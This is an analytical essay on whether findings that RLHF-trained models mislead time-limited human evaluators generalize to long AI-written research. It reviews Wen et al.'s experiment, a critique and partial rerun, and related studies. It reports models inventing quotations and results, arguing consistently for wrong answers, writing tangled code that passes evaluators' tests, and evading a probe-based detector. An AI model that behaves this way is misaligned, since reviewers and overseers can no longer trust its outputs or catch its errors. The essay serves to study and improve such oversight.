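# Do findings that AI models mislead human evaluators on short tasks carry over to long AI-written research?

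## The question and the terms it needs

Several groups are building research agents, which are AI systems that read earlier work, choose an experiment, write and run the code, and draft the paper. A single project may take days or weeks. A person then has to decide whether to believe the result. That person may be a colleague, a conference referee, or a member of a safety team whose employer wants to release a model based on the findings.

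The experiments that raised doubts about people's ability to make such decisions used much smaller tasks. A reviewer might have ten minutes to check one short program. She knows what the program should do, can read all of it, and can try it on a few inputs. If she approves a faulty program, a complete set of tests will expose her mistake. A reviewer of a forty-page paper based on weeks of agent work may see only the paper, and not the scripts, failed runs, abandoned analyses and hundreds of small choices behind it. Nobody has an answer key to check her judgment against.

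In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that reviewers who had ten minutes approved more of a model's wrong outputs after the model was trained on human approval. The question is whether this finding predicts anything about someone reviewing a forty-page paper. Wen and colleagues listed their two narrow tasks as a limitation, and wrote only that they "believe" the result could extend to open-ended question answering and engineering programming, because the same human weaknesses would apply. Research lasting weeks is much less like the tasks they tested than either of those.

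### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of its outputs, often as choices between two answers to the same request, and use those judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would judge an answer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People take no direct part in this last step because asking them to judge every answer would cost too much.

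Wen and colleagues distinguish three standards: correctness, which is what the developer wants; the rating that a person with limited time would give; and the score that training raises, which stands in for that rating and has the same weaknesses. To study the gaps between them, an experimenter needs gold labels, which are answers that everyone agrees to treat as correct. These can come from a full set of tests for a program, or from several readers with no time limit for a question about a long passage.

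Reward hacking means raising the score used in training or testing without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Some reward hacking is harmless because it works only on the reward model. Lambert gives the example of a model that repeats rare tokens (fragments of text) because of a quirk in the reward model; anyone who reads the output will reject it. But if the reward model has learned a weakness that people share, such as a liking for confident, detailed answers, an output that exploits it will do well with people too. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry): the model becomes more convincing when wrong, although its developers didn't intend this. Evaluator deception is a broader term for any output that leads the person judging it to approve something wrong, whether or not the model intends this.

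Lambert regards some mismatch between score and quality as unavoidable in RLHF, since a reward model can at best approximate what people want. Typically, the training score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. This is a reason to expect RLHF to go wrong somewhere, but a weaker reason to expect it to produce models that fool people, because the same pressure also produces needless refusals and padded answers, which users notice and complain about.

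### How often the work is wrong, and how often anyone notices

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer approves. The two rates can move in opposite directions, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust work that has passed review.

An invented example shows how these rates combine. Suppose agents hand in 100 outputs, 40 of them wrong. Reviewers approve 90% of the 60 right ones, which makes 54, and 30% of the 40 wrong ones (the false positive rate), which makes 12. Of the 66 approved outputs, 18% are wrong. If the false positive rate rises to 48% and nothing else changes, that share rises to 26%. If a better model then makes half as many errors while the false positive rate stays at 48%, the share falls to about 12%, lower than at the start.

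| Invented case | Error rate | False positive rate | Right and approved, per 100 | Wrong and approved, per 100 | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 30% | 54 | 12 | 18% |
| Reviewers miss more | 40% | 48% | 54 | 19.2 | 26% |
| Reviewers miss more, model errs half as often | 20% | 48% | 72 | 9.6 | 12% |

The two false positive rates are close to those that Wen and colleagues measured for programs the model wrote before and after training. The other inputs are made up.

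In general, if *e* is the error rate, *f* the false positive rate and *a* the share of right outputs that reviewers approve, the share of approved outputs that are wrong is

*ef* / (*ef* + (1 − *e*)*a*).

Before review, the odds that work is wrong are *e* to (1 − *e*), and review multiplies these odds by *f*/*a*. With the starting numbers, *f*/*a* is one third, so review cuts the odds of error to a third of their original value. At a false positive rate of 48%, it cuts them only to a little over half. If reviewers approved wrong work as often as right work, review would not change the odds.

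A better model therefore offsets worse detection only if its error rate falls far enough. In the example, the error rate has to fall from 40% to about 29% to cancel the rise in false positives. If it falls only to 35%, 22% of the approved work is wrong, a larger share than at the start, even though the model's average output has improved. Error rates also need not fall steadily in practice, because people tend to give better models harder projects.

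The formula also treats every wrong output as equally easy to catch. A lower overall share of errors is less reassuring if the remaining errors are ones that no amount of ordinary review would find, or if a major decision depends on one paper.

### What "the finding transfers" can mean

The mildest claim, about direction, is that training a research agent on human approval will lead reviewers to approve a larger share of its wrong research than they otherwise would. A claim about size adds that the increase will be about as large as it was on short tasks, such as the roughly 18 points in the example above. A claim about mechanism is that, in both settings, training shifts the model's mistakes towards the kinds that reviewers miss.

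People who say that a result "generalizes" rarely say which of these they mean, and each needs different evidence. Using 48% in the formula for AI-written papers relies on the claim about size, which is the hardest to defend. The size of an effect depends on the model, the reviewers, their time and their tools, and long research changes all of these at once. Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers of different ability, which they acknowledge as a gap, so there is little basis for applying the number even to a stronger reviewer of the same short program.

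Either the direction or the mechanism can also carry over without the other. Training might push an agent towards persuasive errors while a lab gives its reviewers much better tools, so that the false positive rate falls even though the mechanism still operates. Or reviewers might miss more errors in long papers because the papers are long and the reviewers are tired, with RLHF playing no part.

This second possibility affects how to read nearly any study of long research. The 2024 study compared models before and after RLHF, with reviewers judging both. A study that finds reviewers missed most of the errors in a set of finished papers lacks that comparison. It can provide a lot of evidence about how far to trust reviewed work, but very little about whether training on approval caused reviewers to miss the errors.

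### Where long research differs

A short program passes its tests or it does not, and the reviewer gives one verdict on it. A paper contains a great many claims. Some can be wrong at little cost, such as a mislabelled axis or a slightly misreported setting, while a decisive error is one that overturns the main conclusion once somebody corrects it. This means that "error rate" can refer to the share of papers that are wrong or to the share of claims within them, and the two figures may look nothing alike. It also brings in another measure, the detection rate, which is the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds nine errors out of ten has a detection rate of 90%. If the tenth was decisive and she recommends the paper after the authors have fixed the other nine, she has still approved a wrong paper. (Whether a large number of errors makes a bad paper easier to reject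 is a question of its own.)

Tasks also differ in whether they have an answer key. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts agree about it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The worrying ones are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's honesty outside the laboratory is one such task.

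A long project mixes all of these. Even work that looks crisp contains judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Without a gold label, experimenters also can't compute a false positive rate, because nobody knows which of the approved papers were wrong, so they need a substitute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist cannot, or research problems that people solved too recently for the solutions to be in the model's training data. Both are sensible, but they obtain a ground truth by choosing questions that somebody could answer, and these may be easier to review than the questions people most want agents to work on.

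Science has usually managed without an answer key because other people discover errors when they repeat the work or build on it. The reviewer of a paper relies on that process and on the work records, meaning the code, logs and intermediate results behind the paper. The ten-minute reviewer needs neither, because the program is the whole work and she can run it. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent builds a test of whether a model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name may reveal the test to the model and spoil the result. A reviewer with the files might spot this in a minute, but one with only the paper would have almost no chance of noticing it.

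How much later replication helps depends on the field and on how soon people act on a result. Bowkis and colleagues think that replication corrects errors well in physics and less well in psychology. They are most concerned about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, because a developer might release a dangerous system based on a mistaken result before anyone had repeated the work. This argument is weaker for an ordinary paper on, say, image classification, where a wrong result wastes time and money until somebody notices.

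A reviewer without the records is judging a write-up, which can change even when the underlying science doesn't. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite 120 full-length machine-learning papers under instructions to preserve the methods and reported values, then had five AI reviewers score the versions. Without any new evidence, emphasizing the reported comparisons raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Scores tended to rise for papers that began with low scores and fall for those that began with high ones. Because the reviewers were AI models, the experiment doesn't directly test how people would respond. The automatic checks also covered structural features such as citations and code rather than every sentence, so the rewrites may have changed some content.

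The remaining difference is in the training. The mechanism in the 2024 experiment depends on a reward for approval, and developers may never have rewarded an agent for approval of research papers. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of current training. Others are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and, more recently, training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade an answer. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a study from Meta, trained models to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan against a rubric drawn from a published paper. The reward did not depend on anyone's approval of a finished paper. An agent trained in such ways might still pick up persuasive habits from RLHF on ordinary conversation and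 carry them into its papers, but that would need separate evidence.

A model can still be rewarded for approval of whole papers. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to imitate peer reviewers and used its scores to train another to write machine-learning papers. The writing model produced three papers from each list of references, and the training pushed it towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. Weng and colleagues state openly that they had it invent the experimental results to save time. Its papers averaged 5.36 in simulated review, against 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. Because there were no experiments, the score could not have depended on whether the reported results were true. This was a research prototype with a simulated reviewer, so it does not show that people would have believed the papers. But it comes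 close to the kind of training that would make the short-task finding most worrying for research. Outsiders usually cannot tell how closely a commercial agent's training resembles it, since, as Lambert remarks, much of the leading work on training stays inside large companies.

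## The 2024 experiment on question answering and code

Outsiders seldom know which rewards shaped a commercial agent, so the evidence on evaluator deception has to come from experiments in which researchers trained the models themselves. Wen and colleagues released theirs in September 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Other groups had already produced misleading models on purpose. One had prompted a model to deceive its readers, another had trained one to slip vulnerabilities into code, and a third had used rewards that invited cheating. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would also become misleading under ordinary training, when its developers only wanted better answers. (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later argued that faults in the set-up made the training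 less ordinary than it looked.)

### From a training score to a person's judgement

Wen and colleagues distinguish three standards: true correctness, a hurried person's rating, and the training score. Training directly raises only the training score. For RLHF to produce a misleading model, the model has to find a way to raise that score without being right more often, and the same method must also work on people. Misleading people is harder than inflating the score because the model gets a training score for each attempt but never gets a person's rating.

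Wen and colleagues nevertheless expected some tricks to carry over to human evaluators, because the score has the same weaknesses as human judgment, such as favoring rhetoric. They predicted that human approval would rise more than correctness, and that evaluators would make more mistakes, especially by approving wrong outputs.

### The tasks, the training and the evaluators

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut the four answer options for each question to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked one and argued for it. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which option was right. She could consult the passage, but reading one of that length takes about fifteen minutes, so she only had time to search it.

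The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs.

The experiment used small models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. After the models had learned to imitate good examples of the task, Wen and colleagues trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO samples outputs, compares their scores with a prediction of the model's usual score, and makes the better-than-predicted outputs more likely. It also limits how far the model can change in one step.

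For QuALITY, the training score came from one of two reward models. The task-specific model was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about passages like those in QuALITY. The general model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers.

For code, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept to simple inputs. The training score therefore gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the untrained model passed. The score's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. The score reasonably approximates a hurried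 reviewer's judgement, but the code training itself used no human approval.

The evaluators were more careful than a typical crowd of online raters. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to evaluate answers to questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well in a trial round. For code, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10 after dropping those who were careless or seemed to be submitting a chatbot's opinions. Evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions from each dataset without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. No evaluator saw the same question twice.

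Each evaluator gave a confidence level from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. On code, answering "unsure" paid $2, the same as being wrong at 75% confidence, while being right at that level paid $4. Evaluators therefore had a financial reason to take a side even when they were unsure, whereas a referee who can't tell whether an analysis is sound can say so and ask for more.

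### What changed after training

Evaluators approved a much larger share of the wrong outputs after RLHF. On QuALITY, this false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 23.5 points with the general one. On code, it rose by 18.3 points.

| Setting | False positive rate, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after | Rise in approval |
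|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| APPS programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Correctness hardly changed. With the general reward model on QuALITY, it fell by 1.8 points, while approval rose by 9.4 and evaluators' errors rose by 7.4. Because every output is either right or wrong and either approved or rejected, these changes determine how many of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. About nine more outputs per 100 were wrong and approved, while the number that were right and approved stayed almost the same. Assuming correctness on code stayed constant, the same arithmetic gives about 14 more wrong programs approved per 100, which again accounts for the entire rise in approval.

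The task-specific reward model gives a stranger result. Under the same assumption, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and about five fewer right answers per 100 outputs. If the trained model had just become more convincing overall, they would have approved more of its right answers too.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise they would have been comparing evaluators on two different sets of mistakes. If RLHF had fixed the easy ones, the remaining errors would have been harder to catch even if the model had not become more persuasive. Using the same questions rules this out. But the published rates leave out questions that only one version of the model got wrong, so they are not quite the rates that a user of either model would face. The same comparison on research would require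 two versions of an agent that failed at the same projects.

The sample is also fairly small. Of the 250 questions in each dataset, Wen and colleagues drew 200 from those where both versions were right or both were wrong, and balanced the two groups, so each false positive rate comes from roughly 100 questions. The whole study took 150 hours of evaluation. Two verdicts on every program would have taken all of that time, so the average program got fewer than two.

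Error rates rose for 71% or 76% of individual evaluators on QuALITY, depending on the reward model, and for nine of the ten on code. Rises this large on QuALITY would have been very unlikely if training had made no difference (p = 0.003 for both reward models). The evidence on code is much weaker (p = 0.049), as one would expect with ten people.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On code, they spent an average of 540 seconds on programs from before training and 558 seconds on programs from after it, and they wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the later programs. But 540 seconds is already 90% of the time allowed, so the experiment can't show what a suspicious evaluator would have done with an extra hour.

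The QuALITY evaluators were also inaccurate before RLHF. They misjudged more than 40% of the outputs, when random guessing would have given a 50% error rate. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they misjudged 58.5%. It is hard to infer from this how RLHF would affect evaluators who start out competent. The code evaluators, who were wrong about 31% of the time before RLHF, are a somewhat better guide.

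For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human ratings, and had people evaluate the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed scores. On QuALITY, this training did not improve the explanations, and many evaluators found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". On code, people became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. This is good evidence that the choice of training score mattered and that reinforcement learning alone did not produce the main result. It is also mildly reassuring about research agents trained mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

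### How the wrong outputs got through

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' explanations to see what had fooled them. Each pattern they found has a plausible counterpart in a research paper, though training would have to do much more to produce some of these counterparts than others.

On QuALITY, both versions of the model invented evidence. Evaluators often found the earlier version's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical, but after RLHF they were more convincing. In one question about open-access journals, which are free to read, the trained model supported the wrong option with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. In other cases the model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong option.

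In a research paper, the counterpart of an invented quotation is an invented result, such as a table of numbers from an experiment that never ran. The QuALITY evaluator could have searched the passage for the quotation, but a reviewer with only the paper has nothing to search, so a model can get a fabricated number past her without any special training in persuasion. The paper-writing model that Weng and colleagues trained made up its results because they told it to, and its simulated reviewers had no way to know. A reviewer who also has the work records can rerun the code, which will usually expose a number that the code never produced.

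Selected evidence is harder to deal with because every reported number may be real. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, put the problem in terms of the chance that a result looks convincing when the claimed effect is absent, which is the false positive rate under another name. Suppose that a single analysis has a 2% chance of looking convincing by luck. If somebody runs twenty independent analyses and reports the best, the chance becomes

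1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.33.

As Kamitani and Shirakawa point out, scientists were reporting results selectively long before generative AI, by trying different subsets of the data or different statistical choices until something worked. An agent with a habit of writing up its best result can try twenty variants over a weekend, and the finished paper may give no sign of the other nineteen. This can happen without any reward for persuading people, so it requires fewer conditions than the misleading behavior in the 2024 experiment.

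The trained QuALITY model also argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Before RLHF, it would sometimes start by defending option A and end by defending option B, and evaluators noticed. After RLHF, it defended the same option throughout, and its remaining errors were subtler, such as one false step in a chain of reasoning. The equivalent in a research paper would be a discussion section in which every finding appears to support the conclusion, including one from a confounded experiment (one where something other than the claimed cause could explain the result).

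A one-sided case can mislead people regardless of how the AI that wrote it was trained. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a user study in which half of an AI's answers were wrong. People accepted more answers when they also saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Among the answers they accepted, the share that were wrong was highest with explanations that argued only in the answer's favour and lowest with explanations that gave points for and against. This part of the study didn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show the effect of RLHF. But the results suggest that asking an agent for the case against its own conclusion would be an easy remedy, including for papers.

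The rise in the false positive rate that Wen and colleagues measured depended partly on how poor the starting model was. A seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 that contradicts itself halfway through a paragraph can become much more persuasive. A current research agent can already sustain an argument for forty pages before any training on approval, so that training may add less than 24 points. The effect could carry over in direction but not in size, and the smaller rise would give a reviewer little reassurance because the agent's false positive rate is high from the start.

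On code, the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branching. In one example, the earlier version had put the key step into a function called "check", which made the mistake easy to find. The trained version used nested loops and no helper functions. The evaluator gave up on following the logic and wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all. However, it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3%.

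An equivalent in research would be an analysis so tangled that a reviewer cannot reconstruct it and only checks whether the reported results look sensible. Two conditions made this work in the experiment: the training score depended only on two tests, so it ignored readability, and the evaluators had to give a verdict on whatever they received. Training research agents on automatic checks could easily reproduce the first condition. The second is less common in research, because a referee can reject an unclear paper and a colleague can refuse to look at the code until somebody tidies it up.

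On code, wrong programs passed tests that the evaluators wrote themselves. Programs the model wrote before training usually failed the first test, while wrong programs it wrote after training could pass all three to five. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit people's tests, since it never saw those tests during training. A less dramatic explanation is that the score rewarded programs for handling the simplest inputs and evaluators also tried simple inputs. A program that handles simple inputs will pass simple tests, whoever writes them.

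Either way, this mechanism requires the training score to resemble the check that reviewers later use. Referees of machine-learning papers also have habits, such as looking for comparisons with earlier methods, repeated runs, error bars, and experiments that remove one component at a time to see whether it matters. An agent could learn to supply all of these while leaving a flaw they would not reveal, such as test data leaked into the training data. To learn this, it would need a reward tied to those habits, perhaps from a simulated referee or a rubric. Imitating published papers would teach it to include the right sections, but probably not to make the evidence in them look good when the underlying result is wrong. A reviewer can avoid the problem with a check that training did not reward, such as rerunning the method on fresh data. The code evaluators could have done the equivalent by testing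 the code on large or awkward inputs, but seldom did.

Finally, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. Evaluators often began by scanning for code that would crash on an unusual input, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. Such lines were mostly gone from the programs written after RLHF, so the evaluators had to look for less familiar mistakes.

This pattern could arise without a reward for approval, since training that improves a model may remove the obvious mistakes first. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, offer some evidence from models that answer questions about images. They had volunteers check statements about pictures within 20 seconds. A false statement counted as obvious if at least four of five volunteers judged it correctly, and as elusive if most people missed it or took a long time over it. They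 then trained three models, rewarding only correct answers. The smallest model's error rate fell from about 50% to 23% on questions about obvious falsehoods, and from 72% to 56% on questions about elusive ones. The other two models showed the same imbalance.

Errors of both kinds became rarer, so users of the trained model would encounter fewer elusive errors than before. But a larger share of the remaining errors would be elusive, so the detection rate could fall even though nobody had rewarded the model for being convincing. This pattern seems the most likely to carry over to long research, because it only requires agents to improve. An agent that no longer mislabels its axes or crashes halfway through a script will still sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from a badly chosen comparison. This pattern is also the least worrying, as long as the total number of errors keeps falling and reviewers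 don't assume that work without silly mistakes is sound.

### A detector that did not work

Wen and colleagues tested whether probing could detect errors that people miss. Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers at Anthropic had used a probe to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in the prompt.

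The researchers built the probe from two short exchanges in which a model is asked whether it is a helpful AI, one with a true answer and one with a false answer. Subtracting the activations for one from those for the other gives a direction inside the model that separates the two. The probe then measures how far the activations for a new program point along that direction. On sleeper agents, it reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, and guessing scores 50%.

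Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to the probe and searched over its settings. Even the best score they found on the RLHF-trained model was little better than guessing. They conclude that detectors that work on deliberately misleading models may not work on models that became misleading by accident, and that developers should stop treating sleeper agents as a sufficient test.

That conclusion seems right, though the failure of one kind of probe on a small model doesn't show that probing can't work. The probe may also have had little to detect. A sleeper agent behaves in one of two ways depending on a trigger, and that difference is likely to leave a clear trace in its activations. A model that writes a faulty program because it can't solve the problem may have no internal sign of the fault. If so, a probe for dishonesty would also fail on a paper written by an agent that had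 misunderstood its own experiment, and a lab would still have to check the experiment.

### The limits Wen and colleagues stated

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were narrow, that they did not compare stronger and weaker evaluators, and that they asked people only whether an output was right or wrong. They suggest studying more detailed feedback, which might be harder to exploit. This matters for research because a good referee judges each claim separately. She may accept the data, doubt one statistical test and reject the conclusion, so an agent would have to mislead her on the point that decides the outcome.

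Wen and colleagues believe the result would carry over to other tasks because human ratings and training scores share weaknesses. They say RLHF might make models better at persuading people to accept inaccurate scientific findings, among other things. If a developer rewards agents for winning approval from simulated or human referees, this argument is a decent reason to expect the false positive rate to rise, though not by any particular amount.

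Wen and colleagues also warn that developers may not notice the problem, because they normally catch a bad metric by reading a few outputs, and these outputs would fool them too. If a lab samples ten of its agent's papers and finds them convincing, it has learned little about whether they are right unless it also reruns some of the work.

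## The attempt to reproduce that experiment

Chandna and colleagues originally meant to extend the 2024 experiment by testing whether a model would learn the same tricks when the feedback came from an AI instead of people. They began by rerunning the question-answering part with the code that Wen and colleagues had released. With roughly the original settings, the training score again rose while accuracy slipped a little. The trained model also chose the same option for almost every question. When they looked for the reason, they found faults that they think could account for much of the misleading behaviour. They published their critique on 1 December 2025 and presented a version of it at ICLR 2026.

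### What the code showed

Each QuALITY question came with two options, A and B. After training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time. Repeating the training didn't fix this, as the model still settled on either A or B. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions, which they hadn't known. If the right answers are split evenly between the letters, a model that always picks A is right half the time without reading anything. An evaluator who sees only one answer, with a fluent argument for it, can't notice this bias, but counting the letters over a few hundred outputs reveals it.

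Chandna and colleagues suspect that the model guessed because it was given too little of each story. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut each one off after 482. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, more than eight times that cutoff. To estimate how many questions were still answerable, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. It may have misjudged some of them, but its reading comprehension was good enough to answer at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

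By these figures, a model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed at the rest would be right about 56% of the time. Better reading could therefore raise its accuracy by perhaps six points over guessing, and any further rise in its training score had to come from the argument.

Neither reward model was given any of the story, only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument. Even a perfectly careful and unbiased reader would often have been unable to tell from these whether the answer was right. Wen and colleagues attribute their result to human weaknesses, but missing information is a different defect, and better judgement in the reward model would not fix it.

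The task-specific reward model learned from human verdicts that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges couldn't read the story either, but they had a tool that marked which quotations matched it word for word. Depending on the condition, they could also question the model or read an opponent's case. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the reward model had none of these aids. It could not penalize invented quotations, so the model in training had a strong incentive to invent them, since it had usually not seen the relevant part of the story.

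Chandna and colleagues complain that the 2024 paper mentions neither limit. That is a little too strong, because Wen and colleagues list the reward model's inputs in an appendix table, and the story isn't among them. But the same table lists only the question and options as input for the model in training, which did get the beginning of the story, so a reader would have had little reason to think the list was complete.

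The faults in the programming task were milder. The settings allowed 768 tokens, split evenly between the problem description and the program. Chandna and colleagues found that roughly 30% of descriptions exceeded their 384 tokens (their summary gives about 35%), so the model sometimes saw only part of the problem. They suggest that the output limit may have rewarded dense code, since a program longer than 384 tokens would be cut off and fail. Helper functions use up tokens, so the limit could explain part of the loss of readability that Wen and colleagues reported. It less obviously explains why programs passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

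Someone had to run the code to find these problems. The paper had passed peer review at a leading conference and included a sensible check on its training code, which showed that rewarding true correctness raised accuracy. But a model that can answer about one question in eight can still learn from that reward, so a modest gain would not have revealed that the model could not answer the rest.

### The corrected run

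Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. Because Llama 2 couldn't hold the longer stories, they switched to Llama 3.1, which has eight billion parameters and takes in 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, a method called chain of thought, instead of naming its answer and then defending it. The new prompts describe a quotation check like the one Khan and colleagues used and tell the reward model to give wrong answers low scores.

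With these changes, accuracy rose along with the training score, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The model also favoured one letter less heavily. A training curve in the appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%. The model sometimes ran out of tokens while still reasoning and never gave a valid choice, which probably explains why the curve starts below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish, but reaching 72% also requires choosing correctly more often than chance.

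| QuALITY, general reward model | What the model in training saw | What the reward model saw | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | First 482 tokens of the story | No story | About 52% → about 50% |
| Corrected run | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% |
| Ablation | Shortened story | No story | Ended little above chance |

The last row is an ablation, a run that removes one change to see what it contributed. It kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but restored the information limits. Accuracy fell to little better than guessing, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as a rising training score with falling accuracy, did not return. This undercuts their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information, because the reward hacking should then have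 returned when the information was removed again. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop it, and they didn't test which.

They answer that the 2024 finding looks fragile either way. If the new model made the difference, the effect may not carry over from one model to another. If the prompts did, making them slightly more realistic was enough to remove the effect. This is a fair reply, and it matters for research agents, which differ from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 far more than Llama 3.1 does. But they also define reward hacking rather narrowly. Wen and colleagues require only that the score improve a lot while correctness does not, so a run that ends close to chance would still count if its training score had risen.

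### What the corrected run leaves open

Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They retrained a model in one of the three original settings. For programming, they inspected the data and the starting model but did not repeat the training. They had an academic budget, and each full-story run took eight A100 graphics processors about three days. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial but think the faults alone are enough to threaten the 2024 conclusions.

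To connect their result to human evaluators, they argue that a model generally has to fool the reward model before it can fool people. This argument holds for the original claim that approval rose without any improvement in the answers, but not for the false positive rate. A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch, as happened when Pang and colleagues trained models on questions about images. The corrected model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and no one has measured how often a person given three minutes would approve those wrong answers.

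But even if the false positive rate rose as much as before, users would probably be better off. Suppose that evaluators approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before the corrected training and 70.2% afterwards, as they did in the original experiment with this reward model. Of every 100 answers, the number both wrong and approved would fall from about 24 to about 20, because the model made far fewer mistakes. The real rates could be quite different, but the example shows that the corrected run can overturn the original bad result on overall reliability without settling whether evaluators got worse at detecting wrong answers.

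The human results from 2024 also hold in a limited form. People did approve more wrong answers from the trained model, and nothing in the re-examination suggests that the evaluators' verdicts were recorded wrongly. The false positive rate from Wen and colleagues covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each QuALITY question in the study had only two options, so the rate there compares two arguments for the same false option. Training had made those arguments more convincing, even to people who could search the story. The faults cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such arguments.

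### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Chandna and colleagues' post includes a response from the original team, Wen and colleagues, but the conference version leaves it out. On the shortened stories, the team replied that popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates inputs. They agreed that the leading labs may be able to afford training on long texts, but thought many other companies still couldn't.

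Truncating text may be common practice, but it can still do a lot of damage in a particular case. Cutting off nine tenths of a story makes most questions about it impossible to answer, which is much worse than losing the last tenth of a document. A developer who knew that seven questions in eight were unanswerable would presumably fix this before training. The reply does give a reason to worry about developers who are careless or don't check their data.

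They defended leaving the story out of the reward model's input as a deliberate choice. They said that people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer, so a reward model without the source imitates realistic supervision. They pointed to earlier QuALITY experiments, including the one by Khan and colleagues, in which judges had no access to the text. This argument is better than the one about truncation, but it doesn't fit their own evaluators very well, because those people could search the passage and so had more information than the reward model that was supposed to imitate them.

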